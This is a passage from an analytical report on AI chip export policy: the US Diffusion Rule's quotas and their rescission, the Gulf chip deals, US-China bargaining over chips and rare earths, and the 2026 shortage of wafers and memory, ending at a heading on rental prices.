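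Several details made the cap harder to manipulate. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for a real sale, although the order could depend on getting the licence. This made it riskier to overstate needs the way American agencies had when they claimed metal in 1943. Licences generally lasted one year instead of four, so a company could not easily hold part of its country's cap unused. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted against the cap. BIS also planned to publish running totals showing how much of each cap remained.

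The rule did not divide a country's cap among its companies, and BIS would have approved applications until the cap was full, which would have favored early applicants. The cap of 790 million TPP was a maximum and did not guarantee any chips. A wartime steel allotment gave its holder a right to steel from the mills, but under the rule Nvidia remained free to sell to other buyers.

Every country had the same cap, regardless of size. The Carnegie Endowment expected it to be ample for most countries, since most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, but thought India would reach it quickly. A government could double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

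### Small orders and trusted companies

Companies had three ways to obtain chips outside the country cap.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | All licensed buyers in one middle-tier country | 790 million through 2027 | 49,900 |
| Small orders | Any one company outside the third tier | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| National validated end user | One approved company, in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
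| Universal validated end user | One approved company from the first tier | 7% of its own total in any middle-tier country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company |

The small-order exemption let a company buy directly from an exporter without a licence if it certified that it was within its annual limit. BIS intended this for buyers with no interest in training leading models. Ten companies that used the exemption fully in each of the three years would have imported 807 million TPP, more than their country's entire cap, and none of it would have counted towards the cap. The Carnegie Endowment warned that one buyer could set up several shell companies to get several allowances, and proposed starting with a limit of about 300 H100s. The rule made subsidiaries of one parent share a single allowance, so the buyer would have had to hide its ownership of the shells. But Chinese companies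 had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and a licence-free route gave officials less chance to check who owned the customer.

The national route was for data-centre owners from any country outside the third tier. Applicants went through a security review by several departments and disclosed their business with military and government bodies in China and other embargoed countries. An approved company's allowance rose every quarter until the end of 2026. BIS set the allowances about a year behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, so a company could build a very large data centre but not one of the largest. Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own allowance.

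The universal route was for companies from the first tier, chiefly the big American cloud providers. They needed one approval rather than one for each country, and had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. A company could put up to 25% of its computing power in middle-tier countries and up to 7% in any one of them. With a million H100s, it could put 70,000 in a single country, which is more than that country's own cap. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half its computing power there. A company at the 25% limit had to install three more chips in first-tier countries for every one it added in the middle tier.

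BIS was using the low cap partly as an incentive, since these routes let a company get many more chips than its share of 50,000 if it accepted American security conditions. CSIS counts 19 requirements for the universal status, ranging from vetting staff to destroying old equipment.

### The case for the quotas

The main argument for worldwide controls was that controlling only a few countries moved smuggling to other countries. Smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted the Middle East and Central Asia, and Carnegie expected new controls in Southeast Asia to push it towards India or Latin America. A worldwide licence requirement leaves smugglers no uncontrolled country to buy from. CSIS adds that caps reduce the global surplus of chips, so fewer can be diverted even if officials can't police every data centre. The argument depends on how much smuggling there was,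 which a later section covers.

The second argument was about where the most powerful AI would be located. The White House promised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to strengthen American leadership "while keeping frontier training at home", meaning the training of the most advanced models. American companies need more data centres than they can quickly build and power at home, and subsidies and cheap electricity would draw many of these centres to places such as the Gulf. Carnegie feared that another strategic industry would move abroad, and that a host government could even seize a data centre.

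Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities gives some support for a quota. If the danger rises sharply once a buyer has enough chips to train a leading model, officials should prefer a fixed limit to a charge whose effect they can only guess. But the danger arises from a single large cluster, whereas the country cap limited the total across all of a country's ordinary buyers. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s in one place would have more than twice the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but the same chips spread among a hundred hospitals, banks and universities can't train a leading model together. The limits on validated companies matched the danger more closely than the country cap did.

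### The case against

Many countries in the middle tier were American allies. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the same group as Yemen. The European Commission said the rule would "undermine U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI. CSIS argued that countries resent being forbidden to try to compete more than they resent being unlikely to succeed.

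Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by CSIS, and the American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was due to lease 628 megawatts of the Malaysian capacity, so much of the growth that the rule threatened was the kind that worried its designers. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia would have gained, because they had needed a licence for every chip and would now have had the small-order exemption.

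Opponents also complained of paperwork. BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions, less than 3% of the applications it handled in 2025. That estimate covers filling in forms, at about half an hour per licence application, and leaves out the much larger job of meeting the security requirements. Big cloud providers already did most of what the rule required, but new companies in middle-tier countries would have had to start from scratch, and some would have had to replace Chinese networking equipment.

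Nvidia and AMD argued that the quotas would push countries to buy Chinese chips. This was unlikely to happen soon, because CSIS judged Huawei one or two generations behind and Chinese makers produced only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. CSIS worried more that middle-tier countries would gradually build less advanced systems that didn't depend on Washington and adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rule encouraged this. It required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers) of the most powerful models trained on American chips, but exempted weights that developers published. The quotas never applied, so it is impossible to know how many countries would have turned away from American technology.

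### Dropped in May 2025, rescinded in November 2026

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. It said the rule's new requirements "would have stifled American innovation". President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week.

The announcement was a press release, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found it still there a year later, unenforced. Companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The confusion also affected the older controls, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the passages that contained them. BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied, according to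 Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced licensing for rented compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rescission removed the country tiers and the validated end-user programme for data centres, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS kept two parts, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception for companies that need chips to manufacture or develop other chips and servers. The other is worldwide American jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips, which lets BIS add a country to the licence list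 without first extending its authority there.

### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023, and they still needed them after the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule. Their governments wanted large data centres and had the money and energy for them, so they had a strong reason to negotiate.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. That week Nvidia announced that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would start with 18,000 of its GB300 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting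 requirements.

These amounts were far above the abandoned country cap. If a GB300 equals about 3.5 H100s, each authorisation equalled more than 120,000 H100s, about two and a half times what a middle-tier country could have licensed in three years. The half a million GB300s a year in the reported agreement would equal about 1.75 million H100s annually, or 35 times the three-year cap. G42's fifth of those chips would exceed in one year what the national validated route would have allowed it in the Emirates by the end of 2027. The authorisations were much smaller than the reported agreement, so the agreement is a poor guide to how many chips the Gulf received.

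According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the licences also required the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. Such a condition costs the buyer less than the doubling Tom's Hardware describes, because the buyer owns the American data centre and earns money from it. The cost is whatever the buyer loses by investing there instead of in its preferred alternative, plus the difficulty of raising twice as much money at once. Through this condition, the American government takes some of the scarcity rent on the chips as investment rather than cash.

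### Published and negotiated quotas

The Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals both limited quantities, but the rule's limits were public, while each Gulf buyer had to negotiate its own. A published quota is easier to plan around. A data-centre company in Warsaw could have looked up its allowance for each quarter of 2026 and checked how much of Poland's cap remained. A company that depends on a deal between governments can't know how many chips it will get or when. The Biden administration took months to help broker an agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never concluded a wider one with the Emirates. The two Gulf companies waited about half a year after the announcements for their authorisations.

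BIS set no caps for 2028 onwards, and a new administration discarded the whole schedule four months after its publication. A company that had relied on the published caps would therefore have planned for the wrong quota.

Negotiation gives the government more bargaining power with each buyer than a published cap does, because the buyer gets nothing if the talks fail. Suppose a Gulf government wants 200,000 H100s, and each is worth $10,000 more to it than the price, or $2 billion in total. If a published cap lets it buy 50,000 without talks, it gains $500 million from those and would concede at most $1.5 billion for the rest. If it can't buy any without a deal, it would concede up to $2 billion. A better alternative, such as Chinese chips of similar quality, would reduce both figures.

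This advantage shrinks when the government has to bargain with everybody. The Carnegie Endowment predicted that the short-staffed Commerce and State Departments would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, and would either accept poor terms or accidentally hold up American exports. A buyer who knows that officials are under pressure to approve sales can also wait. Published quotas let officials save their bargaining for the few cases that matter most. The Diffusion Rule already allowed some bargaining, since a government could double its cap by giving assurances. Carnegie proposed keeping the tiers, giving India and other partners more, and telling governments, without specifying exact terms, that they could negotiate their way into the top group.

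The Commerce Department considered a similar combination in early 2026. Its draft rule offered quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300s. Buyers of more would have needed clearance before applying and had to admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in the United States, as in the Gulf deals. The department withdrew the draft in March, and an official told Reuters it had never got past an early stage.

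## Chips, rare earths and bargaining leverage, 2025 and 2026

The Gulf governments offered investment in return for AI chips. China could instead threaten to withhold rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for the strong permanent magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2025 the American and Chinese governments each restricted exports that the other needed, then traded some of the restrictions away. Each side mostly won the removal of measures that the other had recently imposed.

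### The H20 ban and the rare-earth licences

President Trump announced higher tariffs on nearly every country on 2 April 2025. Two days later China raised its own tariffs on American goods, and its Ministry of Commerce issued new export controls. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths, including samarium, terbium and dysprosium, and for magnets containing any of those three. The rule took effect at once and covered shipments to every country.

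On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials feared that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). China had already introduced its rare earth licences, so they were a response to the tariffs and not to the H20 licence requirement, although later talks linked rare earths to chips.

Both measures hurt companies within weeks. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments. Ford ran out of magnets and had to close the Chicago plant that makes its Explorer, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, which retells a BBC report.

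The two governments met in Geneva in May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side suspended 24 percentage points of its new tariffs for 90 days, kept 10 points, and removed later increases. China also promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. It suspended its April sanctions on listed American companies for 90 days (White & Case, 2025). The joint statement did not mention rare earths or chips.

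American manufacturers still could not get enough magnets, and the United States placed new controls on sales to China, including sales of chip-design software. Talks in London in June led to a more direct exchange, in which China would approve rare-earth applications that met its criteria and the United States lifted the new controls in early July.

Nvidia announced on 14 July that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. US and Chinese officials disagree about whether China gave anything in return. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told reporters "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to The Japan Times. Three days later, China's commerce ministry said that the July removal of the London controls was reciprocal, but that Washington had made the H20 decision on its own initiative (translated in Wang, 2025, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on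 its own initiative, China says*).

Both accounts suited the people who gave them, because Lutnick had to show that the United States had gained something by allowing the chip sales, and the ministry did not want to owe a favour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason, that Huawei already made an equivalent chip. Democrats on a House committee replied that the administration was either misleading the public then or had misled it in April, when it imposed the ban (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump shortly before the announcement. Fortune (2025) judged that Chinese pressure probably played a part, which fits the timing. Even on Lutnick's account, China gave only the magnet shipments it had agreed to in June.

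In August the governments extended the tariff pause by 90 days under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). The United States also agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

### The October escalation and the truce

At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October, China placed controls on more rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Some of the new rules covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, just as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

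Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for a pause in the rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China's pause covered only the October controls, so exporters still needed the licences introduced in April. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in retaliation for American chip controls.

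The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks, and much of the October package had not yet taken effect, so each government gave up a measure it had barely used. The chip controls were not part of the exchange. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that Trump won the truce without offering any chips. It adds that six weeks later he announced that Nvidia could sell the much better H200 to China, apparently getting nothing from Beijing in return.

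### The truce falls due in November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. After the Washington meeting, both sides proposed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods and to extend the truce by two months. American courts had struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, which removed one of his threats. His administration said it would replace those tariffs under another law.

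The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its part of the extension on 5 November, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended the truce on 9 November, the day before it would have expired, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The plan for tariff cuts was still unfinished.

| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
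|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese tariff of 24% on US goods, on top of 10% | April 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Wider Chinese controls on rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US licences for rented compute and for chips in more countries | November 2026 | In force |

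The last of these measures, the BIS rule on rented computing power, tested the truce within a week. BIS released it in mid-November, days before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the lead negotiator with China.

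China's foreign ministry called the rule typical economic coercion (Xinhua, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

The presidents met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They promised to cooperate on AI and drug control but did not set a date for the tariff cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Five days later, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antymony ban just before the suspension was due to lapse. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January.

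China could have retaliated by letting that suspension end. Its reasons for not doing so are uncertain. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, who thinks China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while keeping retaliation as an option. Xi also wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and a former CIA official thought China had probably planned the extension in advance. The extension is therefore weak evidence that American threats restrained China.

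Tensions have only partly eased. On 30 November China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots, and hours later three US departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The US administration had just announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which it might double if talks collapsed.

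The United States also still lacks enough alternatives to Chinese minerals. In July, Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting waivers for Chinese minerals from 1 January 2027, except in rare cases. Officials have since told large contractors that the Pentagon will grant waivers where necessary, as Interfax reported in *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The contractors had warned that they could not otherwise deliver missiles and engines for the conflict with Iran.

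### Why dependence gives power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the classic account of trade as a source of power, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two effects. The supply effect strengthens a country by letting it import useful goods. The influence effect gives a country power over its trading partner because it could stop the trade. This power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it slower and more painful to replace.

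Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so an interruption would have done far more damage to Bulgaria than to Germany. The United States and China, by contrast, depend heavily on each other for different goods.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), look at networks rather than pairs of countries. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, such as the main system for messages between banks. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it or cut off a rival. They call the cutoff the chokepoint effect. American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips turns TSMC's factories in Taiwan into a chokepoint. With its October 2025 rules, China tried to use rare-earth processing in the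 same way.

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger formalize these ideas in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023) and *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In their model, a powerful country demands a concession and threatens to cut off supplies if the target refuses. The target complies only if the concession would hurt it less than losing the supplies. The powerful country can therefore demand more by threatening to stop several goods at once than by threatening to stop one.

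Their model also implies that power rises steeply as a supplier's share approaches 100%. Suppose buyers can switch between suppliers with a constant elasticity σ, which measures how readily they do so. If they lose a supplier with market share s, the cost of the input is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The table applies this to China's shares of world output, with an illustrative σ of 3. The shares for rare-earth mining and magnets come from Antena 3, and those for antimony and gallium are US Geological Survey estimates that The Business Times reported.

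| Chinese output | Share of world output | Cost to buyers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Antimony mining | 36% | 1.25 times as high |
| Rare-earth mining | 69% | 1.8 times |
| Permanent magnets | 94% | 4.1 times |
| Low-purity gallium | 99% | 10 times |

If other countries raised their share of magnet production from 6% to 16%, the multiple would fall from 4.1 to 2.5, so a fairly small alternative industry can remove much of a supplier's power. The figures understate the damage in the first months, when buyers can hardly switch. Shares of world output are also only a rough guide to what American buyers use.

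The 2024 paper adds that countries have an incentive to build such alternatives to protect themselves. Each country ignores how shrinking the shared market hurts the others, so together they divide the world economy more than is good for them.

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why threats between rivals often fail even when the economic damage would be large. Rivals expect more disputes, so conceding today weakens them in the next one. Allies worry less about this and concede more easily. Governments nevertheless threaten rivals more often, because they have less to lose from a quarrel with a rival than with an ally.

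The Chinese and Gulf cases fit his theory quite well. The Gulf buyers agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips, while China publicly conceded little beyond easing its own countermeasures. The comparison is imperfect, since the Gulf states were also asking for more chips and had no rare earths to withhold.

### A worked example of a bargain

The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 how two parties with equal bargaining power would divide the gain from a deal. Each receives its outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed, plus half of whatever the deal adds. For the sale of one chip, this gives

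price = (seller's outside option + buyer's value − buyer's outside option) / 2

Suppose an American chip is worth $100,000 to a Chinese company. The company could instead buy a domestic chip and be $20,000 better off after paying for it, so it will pay at most $80,000 for the American one. If the seller could get $20,000 from another customer, the two settle on a price halfway between $20,000 and $80,000, which is $50,000.

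A shortage improves the seller's position. If another customer would now pay $60,000, the price rises to $70,000. If the American government then removes the buyer's alternative, for example by blocking the equipment that Chinese chipmakers need, the price rises to $80,000.

| Situation | Seller's option | Buyer's option | Price | Gain to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supply | $20,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
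| Shortage | $60,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Shortage, buyer's alternative closed | $60,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Shortage, better Chinese chips | $60,000 | $50,000 | No sale | None |

In the last row, the buyer's alternative is worth $50,000, so it would pay at most $50,000 for an American chip, while the seller can get $60,000 elsewhere. The formula gives a price of $55,000, which the seller would refuse. A sale happens only if the two outside options add up to less than the chip's value to the buyer. A government that expects each chip to cause harm can also block a sale that both companies want. Under ordinary supply, if it puts the harm at $70,000 per chip, the American side needs at least $90,000 from the sale, but the buyer will pay at most $80,000.

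The price is a poor measure of a government's power to win policy concessions, because the buyer loses only its gain if the sale falls through. That gain is the most a government can demand on top of the price. The shortage raises the price by $20,000 per chip but cuts the buyer's gain from $30,000 to $10,000. On 200,000 chips, the buyer's total gain falls from $6 billion to $2 billion.

Suppose the United States wants China to relax a mineral control, which would cost China $3 billion. A threat to withhold chips could work under ordinary supply but not in the shortage. It could work in the shortage if the buyer's alternative were closed off, since $4 billion would then be at stake. If China also expected the concession to cost it another $4 billion in later disputes, as Drezner's argument suggests, it would refuse in all three cases.

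The shortage does make the threat more believable, because the seller loses only $10,000 by refusing instead of $30,000. The situation was nearly the opposite in April 2025, when Nvidia had few other buyers for the H20, which it had designed mainly for China. The ban was therefore expensive for an American company with access to the president. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026).

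Policy concessions benefit the government, but higher chip prices benefit Nvidia, and the government can take a share only by imposing a charge.

### Whether selling chips builds leverage or spends it

Hirschman's two effects help explain the American argument about chip sales. Each chip has a supply effect, because it gives China computing power, and may have an influence effect, by making China more dependent on a supplier that could later stop selling. Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 as a source of influence. Quartz reported that he wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while staying one step ahead of what China could build. The dependence would come largely from software, because developers who have written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, must rework them to run on another company's chips.

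The best evidence for this view is how Chinese AI companies responded when the United States restricted sales. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, notes that these companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years earlier. They have since turned to domestic suppliers, above all Huawei, whose executives have acknowledged that American policy helped. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warned that the same could happen in other countries, because Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and customers there might prefer data centres that match their devices.

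Critics reply that China would have built its own chips anyway. Phillips-Robins notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip controls, and that officials had signalled they would make companies keep using Huawei's products and fill the gaps with foreign chips. Castro's evidence partly supports the critics too, since he reports that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers even after Washington eased its rules. If so, the controls may have sped up the shift to Chinese chips, but new sales will not easily reverse it, because the Chinese government can limit how much its companies depend on foreign ones.

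Dependence is also useful only if the supplier can gain something by threatening to stop sales. The United States cut off H20 exports to China in April 2025, when Chinese developers still relied heavily on Nvidia, and allowed them again three months later without any public Chinese concession on AI. This is the clearest case there is, but it was not a fair test, because China was withholding magnets at the same time.

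The opposing view is that each sale uses up leverage. Phillips-Robins's main example is the H200, which Trump approved after the truce instead of trading it for something. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million H200s in a year if it could. That would cut the American lead in installed computing power from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. He would license a few hundred thousand at most and hold back each batch until China made progress on, for example, rare-earth shipments. Licences allow this because officials can limit quantities and revoke approvals.

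A serious weakness of the dependence argument is that revoking a licence does not recover chips already delivered. If China bought 100,000 chips a year and each lasted five years, it would have 500,000 in use and would lose only a fifth of them in the first year of an embargo. A car factory stops as soon as it runs out of magnets. The faster effect of a magnet shortage helped China in the spring of 2025, although a chip embargo would do more harm over time as newer models needed more computing power.

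Those who favour sales can answer that a government cannot threaten to cut off sales it does not allow. A company that has already moved to Huawei loses little when Washington refuses it another Nvidia chip. In the example above, its outside option has improved, so the threat is weaker. But Chinese developers consistently told interviewers in 2025 that a lack of chips was their main constraint, so the prospect of future sales had value even while the United States was refusing them.

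The evidence so far favors the view that completed chip sales give the United States little leverage. In no public case has it turned Chinese dependence on its chips into a lasting policy concession. Refusing to sell has not won one either, and the evidence covers less than two years of talks in which terms on tariffs, minerals and chips all changed together.

Sales to China may also weaken American leverage elsewhere. Bauerle Danzman points out that controls on chipmaking equipment depend on the Netherlands and Japan, and that nearly 30% of sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, go to Chinese customers. The United States has a harder time asking the Dutch to give up that business while it allows chip sales to China for a share of the revenue. South Korea, which would have had unlimited access under the Diffusion Rule, now faces demands to invest in American data centres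 in return for chips. Allies may accept such terms more readily than China does, but the terms also give them a reason to look for other suppliers.

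## The chip shortage of 2026 and how companies allocate supply

While the United States and China bargained over AI chips, factories made fewer than customers ordered. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the capacity to process silicon wafers have both been in short supply since late 2025. Manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers have had to choose whom to serve, mostly without instructions from any government. In November 2026 some companies began offering others the chips they had rented but did not need, so it is now less clear how severe the shortage is.

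### Wafers and memory

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies were most often short of electricity for their data centres. By 2026 they were short of chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

TSMC prints circuits on wafers, thin silicon discs that each yield many chips. Nvidia's newest chips, called Vera Rubin, and Google's recent ones need TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has used about 100%, and at times more, by postponing maintenance and running machines faster than planned.

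TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for the company's advanced processes was about three times its capacity. True demand is probably lower, because customers who expect to receive less than they order tend to order more than they need, as American agencies did with steel in 1943. Wei has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real.

The outlook has worsened since the CNAS report. In April, Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In October, TSMC said that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

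Memory is at least as scarce. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Making a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as making a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so making more HBM for AI chips leaves much less memory for everything else. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

SK hynix (2026), one of the three main memory producers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. Its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Some customers are considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12, which would spread the limited supply over more AI chips (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

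The main constraint in 2023 was packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, but that shortage has since eased. TSMC promised in October to provide enough packaging, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Most of these forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers fear a shortage. But buyers report the same problem, and TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion this year, which makes the forecasts more credible.

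### Why high prices bring few extra chips before 2028

A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, partly because it needs clean rooms that keep out dust, which can ruin chips. Supply in 2026 therefore depends mostly on earlier investment. CNAS finds that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI chips surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

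For a while, AI companies got more chips by outbidding phone makers for existing production lines. This no longer works as well, because AI already accounts for most DRAM demand and production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year.

TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 8% a year, capacity would take about 14 years to triple. Growth is much faster in the newest processes, where TSMC is concentrating its investment. It expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, but by the spring customers had booked that capacity through 2028.

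New factories will bring some relief. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC said that its second Arizona factory would start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. The Taiwan factory will therefore yield no chips for at least 14 months after its announcement.

Manufacturers also hold back from expanding because they have lost money after past shortages. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders and then could not get their places in the queue back. Customers responded by ordering the same chips twice, manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated demand, and many ended up with idle factories. Repeated gluts have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

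SK hynix plans to build the shells of new factories early but open their clean rooms in stages as demand appears, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. This protects the company from a glut, but it makes future supply depend partly on how cautious its managers are.

### How companies choose whom to supply

TSMC has not raised its prices far enough to bring orders down to its capacity. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Google could not meet its 2026 production targets because it had not secured enough capacity. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices, because Apple is likely to keep buying if AI spending collapses. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who think the company is asserting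 its bargaining power more openly.

Memory makers rely more on price, combined with long contracts. SK hynix has signed agreements of up to five years with 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. These agreements cover more than half its output in 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits, which make it costly to order more than they need. The Diffusion Rule's requirement for a real purchase order had a similar effect.

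Cloud companies have tightened their terms too. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, reports that they now require multi-year contracts, often with up to 30% paid in advance. Some ask start-ups to find a guarantor. Venture-capital firms have begun to reserve chips for the companies they invest in, so a start-up's access can depend on its investors.

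AI developers, in turn, ration computing power among their customers and internal teams. Since March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let subscribers use less in each five-hour session during busy weekday hours, while leaving weekly limits unchanged. This moves some use to quieter times without raising prices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that his company was limiting use and holding back new features because it lacked compute. Inside Google, research teams compete for chips, and the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for allocating them.

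### Rental prices

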